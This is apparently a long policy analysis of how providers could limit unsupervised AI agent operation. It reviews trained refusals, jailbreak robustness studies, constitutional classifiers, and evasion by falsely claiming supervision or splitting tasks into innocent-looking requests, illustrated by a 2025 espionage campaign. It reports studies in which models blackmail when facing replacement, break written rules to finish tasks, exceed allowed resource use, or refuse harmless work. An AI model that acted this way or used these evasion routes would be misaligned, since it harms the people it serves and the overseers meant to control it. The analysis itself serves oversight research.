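The cap also becomes weaker as models get faster. An agent that takes an action every fifteen seconds completes 120 actions in 30 minutes, and one five times as fast completes 600. If one action in five is consequential, the slower agent takes 24 consequential actions without review and the faster one takes 120.

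A limit of ten consequential actions per approval would hold that number constant. The slower agent would reach the limit after 50 actions, or twelve and a half minutes, and the faster agent after two and a half minutes. But a person would then have to return every two and a half minutes, and more often with the next model. Eventually she would either be reviewing full time or approving actions without looking at them.

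As models improve, a time cap lets them do more work without review, while an action cap gives reviewers more to check. The action cap suits supervision better, because supervision is meant to let a person reject a step before too much has happened. It is also harder to build, because software has to count actions where they take effect instead of counting tool calls.

### Honest, careless and determined customers

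An honest customer, such as a company that wants to follow the rule and has staff who can implement it, will keep almost any of these limits in place, even those in its own software. The main risks are that the agent makes a mistake or an employee forgets a check, and gates on the customer's side help with both. An action cap would probably serve such a company best, because the company can count effects in its own environment.

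Careless customers copy sample code and keep the default settings, so the defaults largely determine how their agents behave. Their agents will stop at every pending check if the copied code does, but not if it acknowledges every check. Limits that the provider enforces on its own servers also work on these customers, because they require no configuration.

A determined customer can change anything on its own machines, including permission modes, step limits and the code that fills in acknowledgement fields. It also doesn't have to use the official tool-call format. Gates on tools that the provider runs can still constrain this customer if approval requires evidence that software can't produce by itself. Account-wide limits on tokens and spending can too, but they restrict how much the customer's agents do, not whether anyone supervises them. Otherwise, the provider controls only the model's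 replies, so any other limit on this customer would have to change what the model is willing to write.

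## Training a model to refuse autonomous operation

A *trained refusal* comes from the model's weights, so in principle it works in any scaffold, including one that ignores the official tool-call format. Training it would take the same methods developers already use to make models refuse harmful requests, but the correct response in each example would depend on whether the model is being used autonomously, which its input often doesn't show.

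### How developers train refusals

Suppose a developer wants a purchasing agent to stop before it places an order that no person has approved. The simplest method is *supervised fine-tuning*. The developer collects sessions that reach this point, writes the reply it wants, such as a request for a person's approval, and adjusts the weights until the model tends to reply that way. In *preference training*, each session comes with two replies, one that stops and one that places the order, and training makes the model favour the first. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts the whole task many times. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

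Developers also write long specifications of how a model should behave and derive training examples from them. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6-27B, a specification adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The model wrote 7,137 pairs of test situations and the marking criteria, then graded its own replies. The two situations in each pair differed in one fact that changed the right answer, such as whether someone had authorised the agent to act.

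After fine-tuning on the best replies, the model's score for carrying out harmful tasks on AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, fell from 22.6 to 14.8, and its performance on harmless tasks did not drop. In another test, where an email agent learns that it is about to be replaced, the rate of blackmail or other unethical actions fell from 79.1 to 3.8 per cent. The training examples were single-turn descriptions of dilemmas, while the tests ran over many steps, so refusals learned from short texts can carry over to multi-step agent tasks.

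### What the training set would need

Matched pairs would also suit autonomy refusal. In one version of the purchasing session, the software displays the order and a manager approves it. In the other, a planning program sends the instruction and no person sees the order. The supplier, price, tools and session length should be identical. If most supervised examples were short chats and most unsupervised ones were long coding runs, the model might learn only to stop after a certain length.

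The set would also need pairs in which supervision makes no difference. The nightly email summary described earlier should finish whether or not anyone is awake. Other examples should show people who are present but quiet, such as a programmer who watches her agent for 40 minutes without typing. Without these examples, the model would probably learn to stop whenever nobody had written to it recently.

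### A label outside the text

In Zhang and colleagues' pairs, the prompt contains the fact that determines the correct reply, but prompts often don't show whether a session is supervised. The developer can still label each training example correctly, because it set up the sessions and knows which were supervised. But the model cannot learn to reply differently in supervised and unsupervised sessions if it receives the same text in both.

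A simple reward calculation shows what it would learn instead. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point, stopping early earns 0, and continuing without supervision costs a penalty of λ points. If a share *p* of the sessions with a given text are unsupervised, continuing earns on average

1 − *p*λ,

so training favours stopping only when *p* is greater than 1/λ. With a penalty of 2, the model should stop if more than half of such sessions are unsupervised. With a penalty of 10, it should stop if more than a tenth are, and almost nine in ten of the sessions it interrupts could have had someone watching. More training data would improve the model's estimate of *p*, but would not reveal which sessions were watched. The developer can only choose which error it prefers.

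In practice, the model would rely on the same clues as a provider's detector, which customers could remove. Labels from real traffic would be even worse, because someone would have to guess which sessions were supervised, and the model would learn to copy those guesses.

The provider could instead put the label into the text by having its servers check a device signature, as described earlier, and insert a message that customers cannot write, stating whether a person approved the last action. A developer could train a model to obey that message, but a short rule on the server could use the same message to block the tool call without any training. The server would then determine whether a person was supervising, and the model would contribute its judgement about which actions matter and where to stop.

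### The nearest trained model

No developer appears to have published a model trained specifically to refuse autonomous use. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes the closest experiment found, which trained a model to ask for oversight. At each step the agent chooses to act ("play") or defer ("ask"), while its overseer chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The overseer can replace the agent's action or shut it down only if the agent asks and the overseer chooses to oversee.

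Overman and Bayati fine-tuned two 30-billion-parameter language models, one for each role. The tasks had vague instructions that could lead to harm, such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. The models learned to ask and oversee at risky steps and mostly not to at other steps, and safety violations fell.

This suggests that a model can learn to hand over control at the right moment, at least to another model, since no people took part in that experiment. But the agent learned to ask about risky steps, and harmless tasks have few of them. If the overseer always chooses to trust, every action goes ahead.

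### Restricting a model to a declared purpose

Companies also have reason to make models refuse harmless requests that fall outside a product's purpose. A shop, for example, may want its assistant to answer questions about products but decline to write poetry or code. As with autonomy refusal, whether the model should answer a harmless request depends on how it is deployed. But a model can more easily judge whether a request fits its purpose than whether it is operating autonomously, because the purpose is in the system prompt and the topic is clear from the user's message.

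Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, a study from IBM Research, compared six ways to impose such a limit on small open-weight models:

- a system prompt that states the purpose and tells the model to refuse everything else
- supervised fine-tuning, with "I cannot answer that" as the reply to every off-purpose request
- preference training that favours the same refusal
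- a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and decides whether it may answer
- *circuit breakers*, which alter the model's internal representations of off-purpose requests so that it cannot answer them normally
- supervised fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers

Mistral-7B was tested with two purposes. The first allowed classification and writing tasks, and the second allowed mathematics and working out the results of described programs. The table gives the refusal rate for the first purpose, then the second. "Unfamiliar" requests belong to categories absent from training.

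| Method | Permitted requests refused | Familiar off-purpose requests refused | Unfamiliar off-purpose requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| Preference training | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Probe | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
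| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% / 26% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 64% |

The model trained with supervised fine-tuning almost perfectly separated permitted requests from the off-purpose requests it had seen, but it failed to refuse about half or more of the unfamiliar ones. It had mostly learned which topics to refuse, rather than to refuse everything outside its purpose. Probes and circuit breakers generalised better but refused more legitimate requests, and circuit breakers were hard to tune. Results varied widely between categories, so small differences in the table mean little.

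Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples, while supervised fine-tuning became much stronger as the researchers added more kinds of requests outside the model's purpose. By analogy, a model trained to refuse autonomous operation using only coding and purchasing examples might still run a marketing campaign unattended.

### OffTopicEval

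In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) measured how well models keep to a stated purpose without extra training. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments, and tested 20 open-weight models in each role. Some off-topic requests were plain general-knowledge questions. Others disguised such a question as part of the job, for example by presenting a fractions problem as a check on a customer's transaction.

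The score combines *A*, the percentage of permitted requests that a model accepts, with *R*, the percentage of off-topic requests that it refuses, averaged over the plain and disguised versions:

score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*).

This is a harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low, so a model that answered everything would score zero. The table gives English-language results for some of the open-weight models and two closed ones.

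| Model | Permitted requests accepted | Plain off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.45 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.04 |
| Qwen-3 30B, with reasoning | 82.1% | 99.5% | 93.1% | 88.64 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.77 |
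| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.33 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1% | 83.7% | 27.8% | 70.30 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 63.78 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.84 |

Qwen-3 235B scored 77.77, but this is not the percentage of requests it handled correctly. It handled permitted and plain off-topic requests almost perfectly and failed on most disguised ones. The paper's abstract gives Llama-3 a score of 23.84, but that is the score of the small Llama-3.1 8B, which answered nearly everything. The paper calls Mistral 24B the best open-weight model, although Qwen-3 30B scored much higher in the paper's own results when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning did not help in general, and several other Qwen models scored lower with it.

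These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The closed flagship models were already much stronger, so keeping to a purpose stated in the prompt seems largely achievable. None of the tests required a model to infer anything the text left out.

Two further results matter for long sessions. Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each user message raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from about 54 to 95, but lowered Gemma-3 27B's from about 64 to 51 because Gemma then accepted only 37 per cent of permitted requests. In a separate test with a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B refused 69 per cent of disguised requests at first but only 3 per cent once it had answered one of them. An agent's history is full of its own earlier actions, so a model that wrongly continues once may be less likely to stop later.

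### Refusing the mode, refusing an action, or pausing

A model trained to respect a limit on autonomy could respond in several ways. In *mode refusal*, it ends the session because nobody is supervising, regardless of what the next step is. In *action refusal*, it declines a particular step, such as an unapproved payment, and carries on with the rest. In *pausing*, it asks a person and waits for an answer.

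Mode refusal depends entirely on the missing label. Action refusal and pausing depend on it less, because the text includes the proposed action even when it doesn't mention the supervisor. A model could learn to ask before every irreversible order, whether or not anyone is there. If nobody answers, the order never goes out. But the scaffold could approve the order automatically, and a manager who is already watching would have to answer questions she considers settled.

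Developers' specifications mostly favour pausing. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has the model work within an agreed scope of autonomy that covers acceptable side effects and when to check in. Each scope must also have a time or condition at which the model stops unless someone confirms a new scope. This resembles a session limit and is probably the current practice closest to autonomy refusal. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, recommends pausing for confirmation mainly before potentially destructive actions. On long autonomous tasks, it encourages Claude to avoid losing time to waiting, for instance by making reversible choices and continuing to work. A model trained on that advice would learn nearly the opposite of mode refusal.

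### Training that rewards persistence

Much of the training that turns a chatbot into an agent rewards finishing long tasks without help. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) treats early stopping as a weakness to correct. Given 12 hours to improve a method for merging three-dimensional scans, the base model, Qwen3.5-27B, stopped after 12.1 minutes because it had scored well on a test it had designed. That test missed surfaces visible only from other angles, so the model was wrong to stop. The paper proposes training on long tasks, which teaches a model to keep looking for improvements.

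Such training can overshoot. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models trained on examples of different lengths. On one text-editing task, a model trained at the 8K length setting succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds, while the 16K model succeeded in three and averaged 23. On another task, the 16K model often broke a working program while correcting minor details.

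Training on harmless agent tasks can also weaken refusals of harmful ones. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned five models on ordinary coding tasks, and all five then refused fewer harmful coding requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 19.9 to 3.2 per cent, but GPT-4o mini's fell only from 40.1 to 37.0. When they fine-tuned three models on web browsing, Llama-3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful web tasks fell from 31.8 to 7.9 per cent, but the other two models refused slightly more. All the models completed more harmful tasks after training, partly because they had improved at tasks of every kind. The models tested were all small or older ones.

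*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested stopping more directly, using instructions instead of training. Agents were given three tasks that were impossible to finish without breaking a written rule. In one, the agent had to release software that needed an approval token, but the release manager had not issued one. The agent could always stop and report the problem. When the researchers told it to finish, and repeated the instruction whenever it tried to stop, the violation rate across four models rose from 29.2 to 58.3 per cent.

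Simulated users who asked no questions reduced violations only modestly. In the three open-weight models, the violation rate averaged 68.8 per cent with no user, 53.7 per cent with users who stayed silent, agreed or expressed trust, and 41.7 per cent with a user who asked the agent to justify its actions. If a model trained to refuse autonomous operation treated any human message as supervision, it would continue in conditions where violations stayed high. Telling agents to persist is also ordinary practice. Lee and colleagues quote a 2025 OpenAI prompting guide that tells models to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved".

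Reinforcement learning can teach a model to respect limits as well as to ignore them. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks it could complete within the rules but could earn more reward on by breaking them. In one task, the model could get more work done by exceeding its allowed use of an outside service. Only a quarter of the training tasks had this conflict. After 128 training updates, the model gained reward by breaking the limit in 97.9 per cent of attempts.

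Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for any violation. On 32 unfamiliar tasks whose requirements changed along the way, the model trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 53.1 per cent for the model trained on task reward alone. Both completed all the work. The model trained with the penalty also adapted when the instructions granted wider permission. At least a small model can therefore be trained as an agent and still respect limits. But every task stated its permissions in the instructions, so the model could see when the penalty applied. A model being trained to refuse autonomous operation would often lack that information.

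### Weights or outside rules

The main argument for training the limit into the weights is that it stays with the model wherever the model runs and can cover the commands in prose that a tool-call gate misses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that a model's tendency to evade oversight depends on how its developer trained it, and that instructions alone cannot guarantee good behaviour. A model trained to accept being stopped is less likely to look for a way around a gate.

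Rules enforced outside the model are more exact than trained refusal. Under the working definition, an agent must stop after *k* uncovered actions. A server that receives reliable reports of actions and reviews can count these without error, whereas the model would have to infer the count from its history, which the scaffold may have shortened. If a regulator changed *k* from ten to five, the provider could edit one number, but a developer relying on training would have to train and test the model again.

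Rules are also easier to inspect, because an auditor can read the code and confirm that it runs. A trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, which nobody can read this way, so the evidence has to come from tests. If a model stopped correctly in all 300 test sessions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure applies only to sessions like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

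Outsiders can rarely see the rules either. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, chosen because they describe the surrounding software in detail. Forty clearly showed how the agent's tool use was controlled, but only six showed where a person or policy could stop it. Providers may have checkpoints they do not describe, but outsiders cannot inspect those.

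For a model that stays on the provider's servers, it is probably best to split the work between the servers and the model. The servers would verify approvals and keep the count. The model would judge which actions are consequential, including those requested in prose, and would learn to leave its work in an orderly state when it has to stop. If the developer publishes the weights, only the trained part of the limit remains, and someone can remove that with further training.

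## How well the refusal holds against jailbreaks

A customer who uses a model on the provider's servers cannot retrain it but can control almost all of its input. The fourth premise, that the refusal withstands people who want to remove it, therefore depends partly on how well it resists *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. There appear to be no published tests of jailbreaks against autonomy refusal. The closest evidence comes from refusals to produce dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons. Developers have worked hard to defend these refusals.

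### How long safeguards hold out against experts

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says testers found a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they tried. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

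Some AI systems have become much harder to jailbreak. The institute's experts tested two systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's safeguards against biological misuse and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat the other's. The 10-minute attack was already public, while the longer one required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

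These are only two systems, and biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas. The institute often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. Robustness also varies between providers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads a red team (a group that simulates attacks) at the institute, said his team might need 30 minutes to break some of the latest models and five hours to break others. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in its robustness. The institute thinks robustness depends mainly on how much companies invest in their defences.

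Reports from 2026 show a similar spread in how well models resist jailbreaks. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Another team may still jailbreak a model that passed one test, but the gap between providers is large.

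The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes how developers train models to resist each attack they learn about, while attackers look for new ones. One project collected over 60,000 successful attacks from the public. Many leading models now resist most of the older methods, but people keep finding others.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a single defence. Its researchers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what a model may help with. The rules might allow college chemistry homework but forbid help in making chemical weapons. A model generates many examples of permitted and forbidden exchanges, which the researchers use to train classifiers. The original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check requests and another to check replies.

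Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 per cent and the computing power it needed by 23.7 per cent. Participants in a public contest to break it found one universal jailbreak. An earlier prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

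*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system. A probe of the model's internal activations screens every exchange, using almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a larger classifier that reads the request and the reply together. The system then combines both scores to decide whether to block the reply.

The researchers paid people to try to make four designs answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

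| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Universal attacks found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, original design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

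The final design had one high-risk failure in about 1,736 hours of attacks, which took 30 hours to find. The clearest improvement is the lower cost, as the design adds only about 1 per cent to the cost of running a model. The gain in robustness is less certain because it depends on a single discovery. If the final design were no better than the rebuilt original, and attempts were independent, testers would still have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding at most one high-risk attack. The refusal rate fell from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, partly because of changes other than the new design, since the rebuilt original's rate was already only 0.073 per cent.

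According to a footnote, experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort. A zero in the table therefore means only that the paid testers failed. It is weaker evidence than it looks that the refusal would hold against an attacker with more skill or time.

Small error rates add up over a long session, as with the supervision detectors discussed earlier. If a classifier wrongly blocked 0.05 per cent of exchanges, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt almost one in ten harmless sessions of 200 exchanges. In practice, the errors probably cluster in conversations about chemistry and biology, so most programmers would never see one. A supervision detector's errors, however, could occur in any kind of work.

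### Refusals by agents

A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when it has tools. On the AgentHarm benchmark, published in 2024, leading models at the time carried out harmful multi-step tasks surprisingly often, and researchers soon built similar tests for browser agents. Targeted training can help. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, it carried out fewer of AgentHarm's harmful tasks.

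More recent models can still fail badly in realistic settings. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to look for security holes in websites belonging to governments, hospitals, power companies and transport systems. The agents could act without asking for approval. The researchers think an agent should always refuse such requests, because it cannot verify that the website's owner has agreed and the harm could be severe.

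In the main test, the researchers added their own vulnerable pages to the agents' view of real websites. Six of the eight models refused at most 5 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2 refused 62 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 Codex 21 per cent. The researchers wanted agents to examine the target, recognise that it was a real system and then refuse, which happened in 18 of 800 runs.

The models did refuse in other circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never refused in the main test, refused every time when a harmless practice page appeared under a real website's address. Jones and colleagues conclude that refusals depended almost entirely on the user's request and hardly at all on the system the agent could inspect.

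In another test, the agents had to survey unaltered websites and write a plan for testing them, without attacking anything. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified the target as a real system in 95 per cent of cases, but it refused none of the tasks. It probably complied partly because the task was milder. Most of the models' later explanations cited the permissions in the prompt, and 69 per cent cited a defensive purpose that the prompt did not mention, though a model's account of its own behaviour may be inaccurate.

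### The same request with a different purpose

Whether a model refuses can depend on the purpose stated in the request. For *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI security testing company Irregular, wrote two requests. Each asked a model to copy files, which probably held passwords, from a company's cloud storage and then delete the activity logs. The requests differed only in their opening explanation, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

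A single pair of requests does not show how often this happens, but real attackers have exploited the same weakness. Jones and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of an espionage campaign in which attackers got the company's model to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

Linder and colleagues propose that developers ignore the stated purpose and judge the technical content of a request on five points:

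- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the model would supply
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users make such requests

A cautious developer could, for example, allow only requests with low risk and at least moderate value to defenders. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges that experts currently have to rate requests by hand, and that judging each request alone can miss an attack spread over several.

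This approach makes sense for hacking because the actions are dangerous whatever the user says about them. It would not work for autonomy refusal, because supervised and unsupervised sessions can have identical technical content.

### Why resistance to jailbreaks may not transfer

The case for doubting that these defences would protect autonomy refusal has five premises.

1. A content classifier works by recognising dangerous content, which its developer has defined and illustrated with examples.
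2. An attacker can disguise that content but cannot leave it out, because an answer without it would be useless.
3. An autonomous run may contain no dangerous content at all.
4. What makes the run forbidden is the absence of a supervisor, a fact outside the text.
5. The customer can claim in the text that someone is supervising, at no cost, and the model cannot check.

It follows that getting better at recognising dangerous content would not make autonomy refusal much harder to evade.

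Anthropic could add a rule against unsupervised use to the constitution it uses to train classifiers and generate examples from it, but the classifier, like the trained model in the previous section, would lack the information needed to tell whether a session is supervised. A probe wouldn't help much either. It might detect that the model treats a session as unsupervised, but that would still be a guess based on the same text.

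An attacker who disguises dangerous content to get past a classifier may also receive worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues studied two kinds of attack that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 49 per cent in one case and 32 per cent in the other. By contrast, falsely telling a model that a manager is watching should not reduce its abilities.

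The third premise is true of most autonomous runs but not all. A content classifier would find nothing harmful in the output of an agent that reorders printer paper overnight. If the agent were breaking into a hospital's network, its output would contain harmful content and a classifier might stop it, but that would be an ordinary refusal of harmful content rather than a refusal to operate autonomously.

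The last premise is the easiest for a provider to change. The provider could ignore anything the customer writes about supervision and instead require evidence such as the device signatures described earlier. The customer would then have to defeat the proof of presence, and the model's resistance to persuasion would matter much less.

A developer could also train the model to distrust every claim of supervision without asking for proof. An honest programmer at her desk could then say nothing to persuade the model to continue. Results from Jones and colleagues suggest that such a model would also refuse harmless work. GPT-5.2 refused more often than any other model in their main test, but it also refused every harmless practice page that appeared under a real address.

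### Many chances to notice

Supporters of autonomy refusal can reply that a chatbot has only one chance to recognise a bad request, while an agent has hundreds during a long run. A customer who pretends to be supervising has to keep up the pretence for the whole run. The customer's replies may arrive too quickly, approve an obvious mistake or repeat the same phrase fifty times, and a model that misses one of these signs may respond to a later one.

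This reply is partly convincing for careless customers. But more steps help only if they provide new evidence, and a customer could have another model write varied replies at a human pace. A model can also recognise the relevant fact and continue anyway, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with real websites. Its developer had presumably not trained it to stop for that reason, so a model trained to do so might do better, though no published test shows how much better.

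Supporters can also argue that a refusal can be useful even if users can get around it. Many customers leave agents unattended because it is convenient, and some would stop if they had to lie to continue. A written false statement would also give the provider better grounds for closing the customer's account, and give a court better evidence that the customer meant to break the rule.

The UK AI Security Institute makes a similar case for imperfect safeguards. Strong defences on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", which is time for society to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. This works if the delay is long enough to prepare. But autonomy refusal might have to hold for decades, and known safeguards delay experts by hours.

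Only the person who discovers a workaround has to do the work of finding it. If an expert spends seven hours on one and 1,000 customers copy it, the effort averages about 25 seconds per customer. Workarounds can also spread quickly, as those for Anthropic's login checks did. A provider can often patch a jailbreak once it finds it, but it cannot block the statement "I am watching" without also blocking customers who really are watching.

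### How much robustness each aim needs

No regulator has specified how robust autonomy refusal must be. The robustness levels below are rough judgements based on evidence from content safeguards.

| Aim | What the refusal must withstand | Prospects in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage ordinary customers from unattended use | People who will not search for a workaround | Good, if false refusals are rare |
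| Restrain businesses that want to save on supervision | Shared workarounds and routine false statements | Poor without proof of presence or audits |
| Stop criminals | Days of expert work with automated tools, at every capable provider | Poor, since the best content safeguards have lasted hours or tens of hours before a serious failure |
| Stop a state | Large teams working for months, with other ways to get a model | None from refusal alone |

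A refusal that takes ten minutes of determined effort to break could be good enough for ordinary customers. False refusals matter more, because customers who frequently run into them will look for a way around the refusal. Businesses are harder to restrain, because they can save money by getting around it and can build a false claim into their software once and use it in every session.

A new industry scale helps show why criminals and states are even harder to guard against. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The draft rates jailbreaks for cyberattacks from zero to three on the capability gained, the range of uses, the ease of deployment and the ease of discovery. On a similar scale for autonomy, falsely telling the model that it is supervised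 would probably score near three for range and ease, because it would work for almost any task and anyone could think of it.

The jailbreak's capability score would depend on what other tools the customer could use. The Forum gives zero to a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools. If another provider sold an equally capable model that ran unattended, a criminal could use that instead and would gain nothing by jailbreaking the one that refused.

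## How well it holds when a task is split into separate requests

A customer can evade an autonomy refusal without lying to the model by splitting a task into separate requests, none of which shows the whole. This is called *task decomposition*, and it can remove every sign that a request belongs to an autonomous run.

### Autonomy as a property of the whole arrangement

Suppose an online shop wants to revise its prices overnight. The job takes 40 steps, such as reading sales figures, comparing products and changing prices. If an agent does the whole job in a single session, then by step 23 the model's input contains the goal, a tool for changing prices, the results of 22 earlier steps and no message from a person since the first. A model trained to refuse autonomous operation would have a fair chance of recognising it here.

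The shop could instead use ordinary software to store the goal, the list of steps and the results, and to send the model 40 separate requests. Request 23 contains a kettle's sales at two prices and the question "Which price earned more?" The model answers in one line, and the software changes the price. The request includes no goal, tools or history, and a shopkeeper could have typed the same question.

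Both versions change the same prices with nobody watching. Whether a system is autonomous depends on the model, software and people together, so a model that receives only the kettle question has no grounds to refuse it.

The working definition given earlier has the same gap, because it counts uncovered actions within a session. With *k* set at ten, the single session has to stop before its eleventh price change, but 40 sessions of one step each never reach the limit. Counting by task instead would require linking requests, which Anthropic can't reliably do on its public API.

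A single request also isn't good evidence of evasion. A business might write a program that sends a model one invoice at a time and pays those the model marks as correct, because such a program is easy to test.

Some controls described earlier would still work if a task were split. A gate on a tool that the provider runs holds the action however the request arrived. If the provider required a person's signature for every request, the shop would gain nothing by splitting its task into 40 requests, because someone would have to sign each one. But that rule would also stop every ordinary program that calls a model with no person present, such as a website that translates customer reviews.

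### Fragments of harmful tasks

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe by itself. When the whole task is harmful, though, its pieces may still show signs of that harm.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how strong that trace is. They split dangerous questions, which leading models refuse, into innocent-looking parts and compared these with parts of questions that models answer freely. They scored classifiers by *AUC*, the chance of rating a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, scored 0.60, and 0.76 after further training on examples of the same kind.

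The trace is faint, but a developer can train a classifier to find it. The kettle question has no trace to find.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The espionage campaign mentioned in the previous section also relied on splitting. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its software, with Claude directing part of the work, divided the operation into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the software kept track of the operation and collected the results.

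Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made decisions at a few points, such as whether to exploit a weakness, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

The campaign would count as autonomous under the working definition. The operators approved stages of the attack rather than individual actions, and at its peak the system performed several operations per second, too fast for anyone to read. Even if only two of those per second were consequential, the system would have reached a limit of ten consequential actions in five seconds. The same campaign would count as supervised under a looser definition that accepted a person's approval of a plan, because people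 made the most serious decisions.

Requiring approval of each action might not have stopped this group either. At five seconds each, one person could approve 5,000 actions in about seven hours, a workload a state can easily staff. The supervisors were also the attackers, so they had no reason to reject a harmful step.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Its investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. The pace and volume of requests, and how much more data Claude read than it wrote, led them to infer that the model was working largely alone. These signs appear only across many requests, which supports monitoring over time. But a shop that sent one pricing question a minute would show none of them. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so its estimate leaves out any work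 the group did with other models.

### Monitors that judge requests together

Several research groups have built monitors that examine requests together. The monitor built by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues keeps each user's most suspicious queries, up to 30, and has a model judge them together. This requires one extra model call for each new query.

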